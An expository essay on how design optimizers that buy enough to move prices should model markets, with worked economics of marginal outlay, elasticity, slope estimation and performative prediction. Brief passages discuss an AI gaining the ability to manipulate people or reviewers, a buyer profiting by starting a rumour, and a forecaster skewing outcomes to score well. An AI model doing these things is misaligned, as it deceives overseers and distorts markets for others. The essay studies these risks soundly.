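# Design optimizers large enough to move prices, and what they must know about markets

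## Prices as fixed inputs, and when they stop being fixed

A design optimizer is a computer system that searches for the design with the best value of a stated objective, which usually includes cost. Engineers use such systems to size bridges, chemical plants and power networks. The search needs engineering knowledge to identify designs that would work, and prices to compare them. The engineering knowledge can be very detailed, but the prices are usually just a list with one number for each material or component, and those numbers stay the same regardless of what the system buys.

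In the simplest form, the system picks a design x and works out how much of each input that design uses: q₁(x) tonnes of steel, q₂(x) cubic metres of concrete and so on. It then looks for the x that minimizes

cost(x) = p₁q₁(x) + p₂q₂(x) + … + pₙqₙ(x)

subject to the engineering constraints (the beam has to carry its load, the tank has to hold its pressure). Each p is a single number. If steel becomes dearer, the search drifts towards designs with less steel in them, and it does so in the same way whether a mine has flooded or a rival has started building ships.

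*Beyond Price-Taker* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) models a battery that the owner of an 847-megawatt wind farm is considering adding. The farm is on a test network that loosely resembles the grid of the southwestern United States. The optimizer chooses the battery's size and, for every hour of a year, how much power to store and how much to sell. The physical constraints are that the battery loses 5% of the energy on the way in and 5% on the way out, and wears with use. Revenue is each hour's electricity price times the power sold in that hour. The model subtracts running costs and the price of the battery, and discounts the result over thirty years at 5%. Electricity prices are fixed inputs, and the equations contain no households, rival power stations or grid operator. Chen and colleagues call this treatment of prices the de facto standard for sizing such systems, but for the largest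 battery it overstated annual revenue by 178%, partly because a battery of that size changes the prices at which it sells.

A designer can do well while knowing very little about the people on the other side of the market. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic explanation in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose that tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. The users of tin don't need to know which happened. They can economize knowing only that tin now costs more. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. The price depends on what a great many people know and want, but a user can respond correctly without working out any of that.

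*Supply and demand*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes a case that shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. In 1861 a naval blockade of the American South cut off three-quarters of the raw cotton supply to Lancashire's mills, and the price eventually reached six times its pre-war level. Mill owners turned to India. Farmers there switched from other crops to cotton, and manufacturers developed new machines to process it, without anyone directing them. But the mill owners' demand also pushed up the Indian price until it nearly matched the American one. No single mill caused that rise, but a single buyer purchasing for all of Lancashire would have caused most of it, and a plan based on last month's Indian price would have been wrong as soon as the buyer acted on it.

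### When a buyer moves the price

A price taker is a buyer or seller who assumes that the amount it buys or sells doesn't affect the price. This assumption is nearly true for a student buying one second-hand textbook, because many other people are buying and selling the same book. It can be false for a large buyer, and the cost formula above can't be used to detect this, because it gives a cost for any list of prices.

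Replacing the single number starts with the supply curve, which gives the quantity that sellers will supply at each price. CORE Econ builds one by ranking students who own a textbook by the lowest price each would accept for it. The first will sell for 2 rupees, the twentieth for 7 and the fortieth for 12. Some are short of money and others have given up economics, but the curve contains only prices and a count of sellers, not their reasons for selling.

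Economists measure how strongly quantity responds to price by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that goes with a 1% change in price. Macmillan's *Other Elasticities* defines the price elasticity of supply. If a 1% higher price leads sellers to supply 5% more textbooks, the elasticity of supply is 5.

A large buyer seldom has the whole supply curve to itself, because other buyers are taking their share. Residual supply is what is left for one buyer at each price after they have done so. In CORE Econ's market the price settles at 8 rupees, at which 24 students sell and 24 buy. Suppose now that a library turns up wanting 12 copies. At 8 rupees nothing is left over for it. At 10 rupees, 32 students would sell and only 20 would still buy, which leaves exactly 12. So the library's order raises the price from 8 to 10. Eight of its copies come from owners whom the higher price has tempted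 to sell, and four from students who have dropped out of the bidding. With the straight-line curves in this example, the price when the library buys q copies is

p(q) = 8 + q/6

and the number 1/6 is its impact slope, usually written λ: how much the price rises for each extra unit bought. Antitrust economists use the mirror image of this idea for large sellers. As the legal text *Merger Simulation* explains, a residual demand curve combines two forces that analysts often keep apart, customers switching to other products and rival sellers expanding their output. The library's curve likewise runs together the behaviour of sellers and of competing buyers, and nobody could separate them again by looking at the slope.

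A rising price has a consequence that is easy to miss. Bergman (2020), in *Price-Setting Buyers*, gives the arithmetic. A firm buys three units of an input at 6 dollars each, for a total of 18 dollars. To get a fourth it has to offer 8 dollars, and it has to pay 8 dollars for all four, which comes to 32. The fourth unit has a price of 8 dollars but adds 14 to the bill: 8 for itself and 2 more for each of the other three. This full extra cost of one more unit, including the higher price then paid on all the others, is the marginal outlay. (Textbooks can't agree on a name. Bergman writes "marginal factor cost", and Macmillan's *Imperfectly Competitive Factor Markets* has "marginal expenditure".) McGraw Hill's *Monopsony* derives the general rule for an employer hiring workers. Total cost is price times quantity, p(q) × q, and differentiating it gives

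marginal outlay = p + λq

which exceeds the price whenever λ is above zero. Since the elasticity ε of the supply facing the buyer equals p/(λq), the same rule can be written as p × (1 + 1/ε). An elasticity of 100 puts the marginal outlay 1% above the price, which most designers could ignore. An elasticity of 2 puts it 50% above. The optimizer should go on buying an input until one more unit is worth its marginal outlay, and a system that compares the unit's worth with its price will buy too much.

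The extreme case is a monopsony, which strictly means a market with a single buyer, such as an isolated mining town where the mine is the only employer. Bergman notes that pure cases are rare but that many buyers have some of the same power, including armed forces buying advanced weapons, large retailers dealing with their suppliers, and governments paying for health care. Economists therefore also use the word loosely for any market in which a buyer is large enough to influence the price it pays, which is the sense that matters for design at scale.

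### Three levels of knowledge about a market

A design optimizer's knowledge of a market can consist of a price, a response curve or a counterparty model.

The least an optimizer can work with is the price, which in the library example is 8. That number depends on what every student thought the book was worth, but the optimizer can't use it to distinguish one student from another or predict how any of them would react to a large order. A system that knows only prices can compare designs, replace expensive inputs with cheaper ones, and stop buying when the next unit isn't worth the money. It can't predict how its own purchases will affect prices. When the next quote is higher, the system can adjust, but in its model the increase means only that the textbook has become scarcer.

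A response curve gives the price as a function of the optimizer's own quantity. For the library this is 8 + q/6. The slope reflects how people react in total, but the curve doesn't identify who causes the price. With it, the library can work out beforehand that twelve copies will cost 10 rupees each, and decide to buy nine and put them on short loan. Similarly, a system designing a thousand buildings can switch some of them from steel to concrete before its own orders make steel expensive. A response curve can also be a trained model with many inputs. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Jalving and colleagues trained machine-learning models to predict market outcomes from the design of an energy system, then embedded those models in the design search.

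Knowing the supply curve can do harm. Bergman's monopsonist holds down the price it pays by buying less than competing firms would. To do this, it needs to know only the supply curve and the value of the input to itself, so it can exercise market power over people without modeling any of them.

A counterparty model represents particular sellers, buyers or rivals, with their aims, information and likely responses. An exercise in CORE Econ shows what this adds. A rumour that students may need the textbook again in their second year makes owners less willing to sell, which shifts the whole supply curve upwards. A library relying on the formula 8 + q/6 would underestimate the price, whereas one that understood why owners sell could have predicted the shift before placing an order. Another rumour, that the book may be coming off the first-year reading list, reduces what new students will pay.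 A library with a model of the other buyers could work out that this rumour would make its own copies cheaper and that it might profit from starting it, which it could not learn from the formula alone.

Researchers already sort electricity market models along similar lines. *Modelling power markets with multi-stage stochastic Nash equilibria* (2019) begins with power companies that take the price as given. It then considers a "price maker", whose bids both affect prices and depend on them, so the modeller includes the calculation of the market price in the company's bidding problem. Game-theoretic models let the rivals choose their bids too. The paper also mentions an intermediate method, in which the company plans against several sets of bids that its rivals might make, without modelling why they would make them.

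That method and the market simulator that Chen and colleagues used to check the battery both show that the boundary between a response curve and a counterparty model is blurred. The simulator includes detailed information about particular sellers, namely the costs and operating limits of the individual generators on the network, but their bids don't change in response to the battery. A counterparty model is different because it represents the other parties' aims and beliefs, which a system can use to predict their replies to something it has never tried.

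The difference matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to make powerful AI safer by restricting it to one technical field and teaching it little or nothing about minds. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) explain the attraction with the task of designing a mass transit system for a new city. If the AI has a model of what humans approve of, it may produce a plan that suits the reviewers, and their approval is then weaker evidence that the trains will run well. They also argue that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them. A list of steel prices seems safe by this standard. But a system that buys enough steel to move the price will do worse if it ignores its own effect, and whatever it learns in order to do better is information about how people behave. If a response curve is enough, that information is just a slope, but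 if the system ends up with models of its counterparties, it has acquired the knowledge its builders tried to keep out.

### What "must learn" can mean

The question is whether a capable design system operating at scale must learn models of its counterparties or needs only a curve relating price to quantity. "Must learn" has at least three meanings, and the answer could easily differ among them.

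The claim that an optimizer needs counterparty models can mean that it needs them to perform well enough. For a given design task and scale, let V(curve) be the best result any system could reach with an accurate response curve, and V(model) the best result with counterparty models as well. The models are needed if the required result is above V(curve) but no higher than V(model). For example, it might be impossible to build a factory within a fixed budget without knowing which supplier is desperate for orders, but with a looser budget, the curve might be enough.

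A weaker reading is that the models are merely profitable, meaning that V(model) exceeds V(curve) by more than the cost of obtaining them. An operator would then want them, and a competitor may already have them, but a cautious builder could leave them out and accept a somewhat more expensive factory. Whether builders would accept that depends on incentives and rules, and accepting it seems likely to get harder as the sums grow.

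Training can also produce models of counterparties whether or not the task calls for them. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about AI developing human models "by default". They expect this to be much more likely for a system trained on human text and video than for one trained in a computer-generated virtual world, and they point out that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them. A design optimizer built on a large language model would have a good deal of knowledge about buyers and sellers before its first purchase. Conversely, a system trained only on orders too small to move prices would have had no chance to learn how the market responds, however useful that knowledge would be.

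Comparing V(curve) with V(model) can show whether counterparty models are needed or profitable, but finding out what a trained system contains requires examining the system. If the sellers' responses depend only on how much the optimizer buys, and the optimizer already has an accurate curve, then information about who the sellers are adds nothing and the two values are equal. The values differ when the responses depend on something else, such as what the sellers have heard about next year's orders. Counterparty models could also help, more modestly, when the optimizer has bought too rarely to estimate the curve from its own purchases and has to infer it from information about the sellers.

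## Checking whether a buyer is large enough to move the price

A design optimizer that buys too little to affect prices can keep its price list and needs neither a response curve nor a counterparty model, so its builders should start by checking whether it is that small. Market share alone is a poor guide. A buyer that takes 5% of a market may move the price a little or a lot, depending on how easily sellers can supply more and how readily other buyers will buy less.

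### From market share to marginal outlay

A better test combines the buyer's share with two elasticities. Let ε be the elasticity of supply, and let η be the percentage by which the other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Suppose that 100 units change hands and that the optimizer takes a share s of them, so that it has 100s units and everyone else has 100(1 − s). If the price rises by 1%, sellers supply ε more units and the other buyers give up (1 − s)η units. The optimizer can have all of these, and as a percentage of the 100s units it already had, they come to

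elasticity of residual supply = (ε + (1 − s)η) / s

The marginal outlay is then price × (1 + 1/that elasticity), by the rule in the previous section.

We can check the formula with the library that wanted 12 textbooks. At 10 rupees it buys 12 of the 32 copies sold, so s is 0.375. On the straight-line curves of that example, ε is 1.25 and η is 1 at this price. The formula gives an elasticity of 5, so the marginal outlay is 20% above the price, or 12 rupees. Adding λq to the price gives the same answer, 10 + 12/6 = 12.

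Antitrust lawyers use the reciprocal of this elasticity. *Buyer Power*, by the law professor Maurice Stucke, presents it as Roger Blair and Jeffrey Harrison's "buying power index", which measures how far a large buyer can push the outcome away from the competitive one. But courts and regulators often look only at s. Under the European guidelines that Stucke describes, a buyer with 30% or less of its purchasing market is presumed to be acting lawfully, apart from certain hardcore restrictions, and one American court dismissed a claim because a share of around 40% was too low.

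With both elasticities at 0.5, a buyer with a 1% share has a marginal outlay about 1% above the price, and a buyer with a 30% share has one about 35% above it. If both elasticities were 5, the gap for the buyer with 30% would be only 3.5%. If both were 0.1, as they might be for a specialized part with no substitute and no spare factory, a buyer with 5% would face a gap of 26%. Stucke suggests a sliding scale, on which a plaintiff suing a buyer with a lower share has to show more about the alternatives open to sellers and to other buyers. Carstensen (2012) also points to appeals court decisions in which buyers could do harm at levels of concentration quite different from those that matter for sellers.

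A buyer's share of the market depends on how the market is defined. In 1986 an American court ruled against a merger of Californian rice mills. It looked at the mills' position in California because the growers couldn't economically ship their unmilled rice out of the region or feasibly switch to other crops. The mills would have looked harmless if the court had used their share of world rice. Similarly, an optimizer that buys steel should use its share of the right grade, within delivery distance, in the months when it needs the steel. That share can easily be a hundred times its share of annual world output.

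### What it costs to ignore one's own effect

The gap between price and marginal outlay measures how misleading the price is, but not how much money the buyer loses by relying on it. For that, one also needs to know what the purchases are worth. Suppose that q units bring a benefit of aq − bq²/2. The first unit is worth about a, and each further unit is worth b less than the one before. The price is p₀ + λq, where λ is the impact slope. The surplus, meaning benefit minus bill, is

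(a − p₀)q − (b/2 + λ)q²

and it is largest at q* = (a − p₀)/(b + 2λ).

A buyer that acts as a price taker can miss this quantity in two ways. A re-quoting price taker adjusts its order to each new quote but never foresees its own effect on the price. If its orders converge, which isn't guaranteed, they do so where one more unit is worth exactly the current price, at q = (a − p₀)/(b + λ). A committed price taker fixes its order at (a − p₀)/b, based on the first quote, p₀, and then pays whatever price results.

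The surplus is a parabola that starts at zero when q is zero and peaks at q*. For any such parabola, the fraction of the best surplus lost equals the square of the fraction by which q misses q*. The re-quoting price taker buys too much by the fraction λ/(b + λ), and the committed one by 2λ/b, so their losses are

re-quoting: (λ/(b + λ))²

committed: 4λ²/b²

At λ/b = 0.1, the re-quoting buyer purchases 9% too much and loses 0.8% of the best surplus, while the committed buyer purchases 20% too much and loses 4%. The re-quoting buyer's loss reaches 25% at λ/b = 1. The committed buyer loses the entire surplus at λ/b = 0.5, and above that ratio it would do better to buy nothing.

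Small buyers lose almost nothing because the loss grows with the square of their effect on the price. A buyer that slightly overshoots q* makes a few bad purchases, each worth only slightly less than it cost. Halving the buyer's effect on the price roughly halves both the number of bad purchases and the average loss on each, so the total loss falls to about a quarter.

These losses depend on λ/b, the buyer's own elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of residual supply. The results below assume that the buyer's own elasticity is 0.5, the same as the other two elasticities, and that the curves are straight lines. Shares and elasticities are measured at the point where a re-quoting buyer ends up.

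| Market share | Marginal outlay above price | Surplus lost, re-quoting | Surplus lost, committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.0025% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 0.06% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 35% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 86% | 9% | 73% |

On these figures most buyers could keep their price lists, but a design optimizer may not resemble an ordinary buyer, because its job is to find substitutes. Suppose it can redesign freely enough to have an elasticity of 5, with the other two elasticities still at 0.5. With a 10% share, it loses 12% of the best surplus if it re-quotes and more than the entire surplus if it commits. These percentages are higher partly because the surplus itself is smaller, since a buyer with good alternatives gains less from any one material. But the loss is also larger in money, rising from 0.25% of the bill to about 1.3% for the re-quoting buyer.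 A system that switches its whole design to aluminium when aluminium looks slightly cheaper loses more from a misleading price than one that was going to use aluminium anyway.

### What theory says about large markets

Economists have proved several theorems about when price taking is a reasonable assumption. These theorems usually concern whether a trader could gain by behaving strategically, for example by pretending to want less than it does.

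*The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) shows that truthfully announcing one's demand at each price is generally not the best reply to what everyone else is doing, however many traders there are. But the gain from doing anything else goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that the economy either grows by replication, with every participant copied the same number of times, or approaches a limiting economy in which the equilibrium price varies continuously. The continuity condition rules out markets where a tiny change in what people want can make the price jump, since even a tiny buyer might cause such a jump.

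This result leaves open how large is large enough. Later work studied how quickly traders' influence shrinks as a double auction grows. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit offers, and a rule picks a price that balances the two. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studied one version. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) then proved that with m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which any trader misreports its true value is at most some constant divided by m. The gains from trade wasted as a result are at most some constant divided by m². With ten times as many traders, the first bound falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. The square arises for much the same reason as in the parabola above, although here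 the loss is the whole market's rather than one buyer's.

Those theorems assume that each trader's valuation is independent of everyone else's, which is a strong assumption for a material such as copper, where one buyer's reasons for wanting more probably apply to other buyers too. *Price Discovery* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2018) extends the analysis to correlated values and to cases in which one trader's information bears on what the good is worth to another. A trader that accounts for little of the quantity traded can also affect the price if it has important private information. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* describes a market with few privately informed producers, who can influence the price through what their behaviour reveals. Replicating the economy reduces this effect too, because each producer then has less information that nobody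 else has. The share formula doesn't measure this effect. If sellers believe that an optimizer forecasts demand unusually well, a small order from it might lead all of them to raise their prices, by an amount that depends on their beliefs rather than on how many tonnes it bought.

For thin markets, with a handful of traders, Weretka (2005), in *Endogenous Market Power*, derives the impact slope from the traders' own preferences and costs. The simplest case has I identical traders, for each of whom an extra unit is worth γ less than the one before. If one trader takes an extra unit, the other I − 1 must give it up between them, and the price has to rise enough to persuade them. Price takers would each part with 1/γ of a unit for every unit of price. Traders who know that they have an impact slope M of their own respond less, and part with only 1/(γ + M). The price must therefore rise by (γ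 + M)/(I − 1). Because all the traders are alike, that rise is itself M, and solving the equation gives

M = γ/(I − 2)

With twelve traders the slope is a tenth of γ. Since γ corresponds to b in the loss formula, a trader who re-quoted while the other eleven behaved strategically would lose the 0.8% calculated above. With three traders the slope equals γ and the loss is 25%. With two, the equation has no solution, because each trader's reluctance to adjust increases the other's without limit. Weretka calls this mutual reinforcement. Because of it, a buyer who assumes that the others are price takers will underestimate the slope, by half when there are three traders.

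Weretka also finds that the slope depends on how steeply the trading partners' costs rise. Where each extra unit costs nearly the same to produce, an industry with few firms can be fairly competitive, so counting sellers is not a reliable test either. That conclusion depends on sellers adjusting their output as Weretka assumes. The older Cournot model, in which each firm picks a quantity and takes its rivals' quantities as given, predicts less competitive results. Like the monopsonist in the previous section, Weretka's traders can choose their quantities knowing only the slope at the current price, not the preferences and costs behind it.

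### A threshold from environmental accounting

Environmental engineers use life-cycle assessment to add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, and they have to decide whether the product is big enough to change the industries that supply it. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *ILCD Handbook* (2010) gives a numerical rule for doubtful cases. An analyst should generally assume large-scale consequences if the decision being studied adds more to annual demand than the capacity the industry replaces each year. If the industry replaces more than 5% of its capacity a year, the threshold is 5%.

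If a material has an installed capacity of 10 million tonnes a year and its plants last 25 years, the industry replaces 4% of them each year. A decision that adds more than 400,000 tonnes of annual demand therefore counts as large. If the plants lasted only ten years, the replacement rate would be 10%, but the threshold would be capped at 500,000 tonnes.

The rule is easy to apply because it needs only tonnages, but tonnages alone can't establish that a purchase will leave the price unchanged. A buyer taking 3% of a market in which both elasticities are 0.1 is below the 4% threshold, but its marginal outlay is 15% above the price. The rule was meant to predict whether anyone will build or close a plant, and the price can rise a lot before that happens.

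Other practitioners object to the handbook's advice to model small decisions with average data for the whole industry and to reserve marginal data, which describe the producers who actually change their output, for large decisions. Ekvall, Azapagic and colleagues (2016), in *Attributional and consequential LCA in the ILCD handbook*, argue that this advice is inconsistent with the handbook's own aims and with a lot of earlier research, which held that marginal data were the right choice for small changes. Weidema (2014), in *ILCD handbook situation A or B?*, argues that there would be no point in assessing a decision if it had no effects.

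The library example supports their point. The library's 12 copies displaced four students, and an order for three would still have displaced one. As the order gets smaller, the library's effect on its own bill shrinks much faster than the order does, but its effect on other people shrinks only in proportion. An optimizer whose objective includes emissions can therefore be small enough to treat prices as fixed and still get the emissions wrong. For instance, if the supply of scrap is fixed, a design that uses recycled aluminium pushes some other buyer towards new metal, whether it uses one tonne or a million.

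### Why the answer depends on the time allowed

Both elasticities usually grow with time. Within a few months, sellers can only run their existing plants harder, and buyers are mostly stuck with the designs they have. Over several years, sellers can open mines and factories, and buyers can redesign.

Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2024), in *Energy Transition Metals*, estimated supply elasticities for copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium to find out whether these metals might be a bottleneck for the move away from fossil fuels. As is usual, copper output responds more over time. A 10% price increase caused by higher demand raises it by roughly 3.5% within the same year and 7.5% after twenty years. For lithium the figures are about 17% and 25%.

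Suppose a buyer has 10% of the copper market and, for simplicity, that the other buyers' elasticity is always 0.5. The buyer's marginal outlay is 12.5% above the price within the year and 8.3% above it in the long run. If its operator ignores gaps below 10%, the buyer fails the test for an order this year but passes it for a programme spread over decades. The two figures would differ more if the other buyers also had more time to adjust in the long run. A buyer with 10% of the lithium market passes in both cases, with gaps of 4.7% and 3.3%.

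The right elasticity is the one for the time between order and delivery. A plan for a thousand buildings over twenty years may need a short-run test for the first fifty and a long-run test for most of the rest. Long-run figures are little help to buyers who need the goods now, as buyers found in the memory-chip shortage. Telling a supplier about an order three years ahead gives it time to expand, but may weaken the buyer's position in negotiations.

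### Many copies of one small buyer

So far the buyer has been a single organization. Now suppose three hundred construction firms rent the same design optimizer, and each has 0.1% of the market for some grade of steel. If all the elasticities are 0.5, each firm's marginal outlay is 0.1% above the price, and a firm that commits its order at the first quote loses about a millionth of its best surplus, so every firm easily passes the test.

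Together they have 30% of the market. If the copies work from the same price list, they may all pick the same grade in the same week without communicating. Three hundred human engineers would be less likely to do this because they have different habits and preferences about suppliers and steel. If all the copies commit at the first quote, the firms jointly lose the 12.5% shown in the table for a 30% buyer.

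The large-market theorems don't rule this out, because replication in them adds sellers along with buyers, and each trader still decides separately. Copying software adds no steelworks, and every copy shares the same flaws in reasoning. The handbook's threshold can miss the effect too, because it covers only the consequences of "the analysed decision alone". No single building uses anywhere near 5% of steel capacity, but a software vendor's decision to change how the optimizer ranks materials might shift demand by close to that much.

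The test can even become more reassuring as the danger grows. Suppose the copies can substitute so easily that each has an elasticity of 5. To any one copy, the other 299 then look like buyers who will buy much less if the price rises slightly, so its marginal outlay falls from 0.1% above the price to about 0.04% above it. But if all the copies commit to their orders before they see the price move, their joint loss is about twelve times the largest surplus they could have had.

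A vendor can correct for this by running the test on the combined share, but it must be careful how it uses the result. In the case with elasticities of 0.5, about 10 of the 12.5 percentage points come from failing to foresee the price. The firms can recover these if each copy uses the price that will hold once all the orders are in. They can gain the remaining 2.3 points only by jointly buying less than competing buyers would, to keep the price down, as a buyers' cartel does. In the 1960s, after a poor durum wheat harvest, American macaroni makers agreed on a recipe that was half farina, which held down the price of durum. A federal appeals court ruled in 1965 that the agreement was illegal. It is much less clear whether firms that separately rent the same optimizer have agreed to anything, but such a system could produce the same kind of coordinated recipe change.

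To predict the price, a copy needs a response curve and an estimate of the total order. The vendor could supply that estimate as one number. Without it, a copy could assume that the other copies will do whatever it does, and so predict what three hundred rival buyers will do by running its own calculation once. This is a counterparty model in a narrow sense, since it predicts how particular rivals will respond, but it requires no knowledge of human psychology. The prediction gets worse as the firms' projects and quotes vary more, but their orders are then also less likely to arrive together.

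## Estimating how the price responds to one's own purchases

An optimizer too large to ignore its own effect on prices needs to know its impact slope, λ. Fitting a straight line to the quantities and prices of its past orders usually gives the wrong slope, and a longer record doesn't help.

### Why the purchase record misleads

Let p₀ be the price that would have held if the optimizer had bought nothing, so that it actually pays p₀ + λq. Other buyers and sellers move p₀ between one order and the next. A line fitted by least squares to the record then has

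fitted slope = λ + Cov(p₀, q) / Var(q)

where the covariance, Cov, measures whether p₀ and q rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, measures how much the orders vary. The extra term vanishes only if the orders have nothing to do with p₀. A system built to save money breaks that condition on purpose, because it buys less steel when steel is dear.

The re-quoting price taker of the previous section buys until one more unit is worth the current price, so p = a − bq for every order. If only p₀ changes, the points lie on this line, the optimizer's own demand curve, and the price seems to fall as purchases grow. If only the optimizer's needs (a) change, the points lie on the response curve and the fitted slope is λ. If both vary independently, the fitted slope is an average of λ and −b, weighted by the variances of a and p₀ respectively. With equal variances and b = λ, the average is zero,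 and the buyer's orders appear to have no effect on the price even though every order moves it.

The estimate can also be too high. When a building boom increases both the optimizer's orders and other buyers' orders, the fitted slope includes the price increase that the other buyers caused.

Angrist and Krueger explain in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (2001) that when supply and demand both shift, the recorded prices and quantities are points on both curves, and a line through them traces neither. In 1914, the economist Henry Moore announced a "new type" of demand curve, for pig iron, which sloped upwards. Philip Wright pointed out in a review that it could be the supply curve.

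### Shocks, experiments and quotes

Wright set out a remedy in an appendix to a 1928 book, which *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) ranks far ahead of anything else written at the time on cause and effect in statistics or economics. The remedy is to find something that shifts one curve but not the other. Bad weather shrinks the flaxseed harvest but doesn't change how much linseed oil people want, so the price changes that follow bad weather trace out the demand curve. Economists call such an outside shock an instrument. Angrist and Krueger explain that the method uses only part of the variation in the data, and that if the instrument is valid, this part is unrelated to anything the analyst has left out.

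A buyer estimating its own response curve needs a shock to its own purchases, such as a late building permit that delays only the optimizer's projects. Weather and mine accidents don't work because they move p₀. If the optimizer orders 500 tonnes less in the months with late permits, and the price in those months averages 10 dollars less, then λ is 10/500, or 2 cents for each extra tonne. The optimizer's operators are better placed than an outside economist to find such shocks, because they can check their logs for order changes that had nothing to do with the market, such as a client adding a floor.

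Instruments can fail in ways that are hard to spot. Zoutman, Gavrilova and Hopland showed that a change in a single tax can reveal the elasticities of both supply and demand. Watson (2021) shows in *Estimating Both Supply and Demand Elasticities* that this works only if the tax doesn't disturb other markets. A tariff on steel, for example, could push some buyers towards aluminium, which would raise aluminium prices and send a few of those buyers back to steel.

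An analyst without an instrument may still be able to bound the slope. MacKay and Miller (2025), in *Estimating Models of Supply and Demand*, show that an assumption about how hidden demand and cost shocks vary together can replace an instrument, and that a weaker assumption still gives bounds. For example, if the operators are sure that the optimizer doesn't tend to buy more when p₀ is high, the extra term in the formula above can't be positive, so the true slope is at least as large as the fitted one.

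The most dependable instrument is a random change that the buyer makes to its own orders. Before each order, a computer adds δ units to the planned quantity or subtracts δ, with equal probability. The average price after additions minus the average price after subtractions, divided by 2δ, estimates λ. Nothing in the market can influence the random choice, so the extra term disappears.

The drawback is that this takes many orders. If prices vary for other reasons with standard deviation σ, the standard error after n orders is about σ/(δ√n). Take the library from the earlier sections, whose slope is 1/6 of a rupee per copy, and suppose that the price otherwise varies by half a rupee. With δ at one copy, the library needs 900 orders to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the slope, which takes 75 years at one order a month. With δ at three copies, it needs only 100 orders. Each experimental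 order then costs nine times as much in lost surplus, because the loss grows with the square of the deviation, so the total cost is the same. But larger experiments also risk covering a range over which the slope changes. In financial markets, the price moves roughly with the square root of the order size, so a slope measured on small trades is badly wrong for large ones.

Suppliers' quotes are the quickest source of an estimate. The buyer asks for prices on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes on the same day, so that p₀ is the same for each, and gets three points on the price curve without buying anything. But a quote is an opening offer, which the supplier may have padded. If the buyer asks ten suppliers about 10,000 tonnes, the suppliers may also think that demand has risen by 100,000 tonnes and raise their quotes. Quotes seem most useful as a first guess, which the buyer can correct as invoices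 come in.

### When a decision changes its own data

Once the optimizer acts on an estimate, its orders affect the prices used in the next estimate. Machine-learning researchers study this loop as performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it was about. Traffic forecasts are a modern example. If a popular service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and congest it.

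The formal theory, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a rule that gives, for every model one might use, the data that would result from using it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once its own effect on the data is included. Refitting again and again leads to a unique stable model if

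ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For a re-quoting price taker with straight-line curves, the next order is

q(next) = (a − p₀ − λq) / b

In this case γ is b, β is 1 and ε is λ, so the condition becomes λ < b. Suppose the library's first copy is worth about 12 rupees and each further copy a third of a rupee less, so a = 12 and b = 1/3, with p₀ = 8 and λ = 1/6 as before. At the first quote of 8 rupees it orders 12 copies, which raises the price to 10 rupees. At that price it orders only 6 copies, which lowers the price to 9 rupees, and it then orders 9 copies. The next orders are 7.5 and 8.25 copies, and each order is half as far from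 8 copies as the one before.

Now suppose the library has good substitutes for the book, so that b is only 1/9, and a is 9⅓. It again starts by ordering 12 copies at 8 rupees. This raises the price to 10, at which it wants none, so the price falls back to 8 and it orders 12 again, forever. A design optimizer that can easily replace one material with another also has a small b, which makes such swings more likely. The operators can stop them by moving each order only part of the way to the new target. In this example, 40% of the way is enough.

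Even when the orders settle, they are too large, as the previous section showed. In the first example, the library ends up with 8 copies instead of 6 and loses a ninth of the largest possible surplus. It can't see this loss in its invoices. At 8 copies the price is 9.33 rupees and one more copy is worth 9.33, so each new quote confirms the decision. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. To find the best order, the library has to know what the price would be at 6 copies, and it won't learn that by buying 8.

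*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives methods for constructing confidence intervals for both kinds of point. For the optimal point, the method first estimates how the data respond to the decision, then optimizes against that estimate. For the library, the first step means estimating λ. Past data may not be enough for this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the response can be recovered if past decisions were suitably randomized, and in a few other cases, but that the guarantees fail when each decision was a continuous, deterministic function of the conditions at the time. Many optimizers make decisions in roughly this way, which is another reason to use the coin.

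A separate price forecaster may have an incentive to forecast inaccurately if its forecasts affect prices. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster that is scored for accuracy and can influence what it forecasts. The forecast with the best expected score generally doesn't match the probabilities that result from announcing it, because the forecaster can gain by pushing the outcome towards something easier to predict. In the paper's simulations, errors above 5–10% were common. Stable forecasts do match the probabilities that result from announcing them, and repeated refitting leads to them or close to them. Stability is therefore a sensible goal for the forecaster, even though it is second best for the buyer. However, there can be several stable forecasts. In the paper's example of a newspaper's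 AI forecasting a bank run, announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would each make that number correct.

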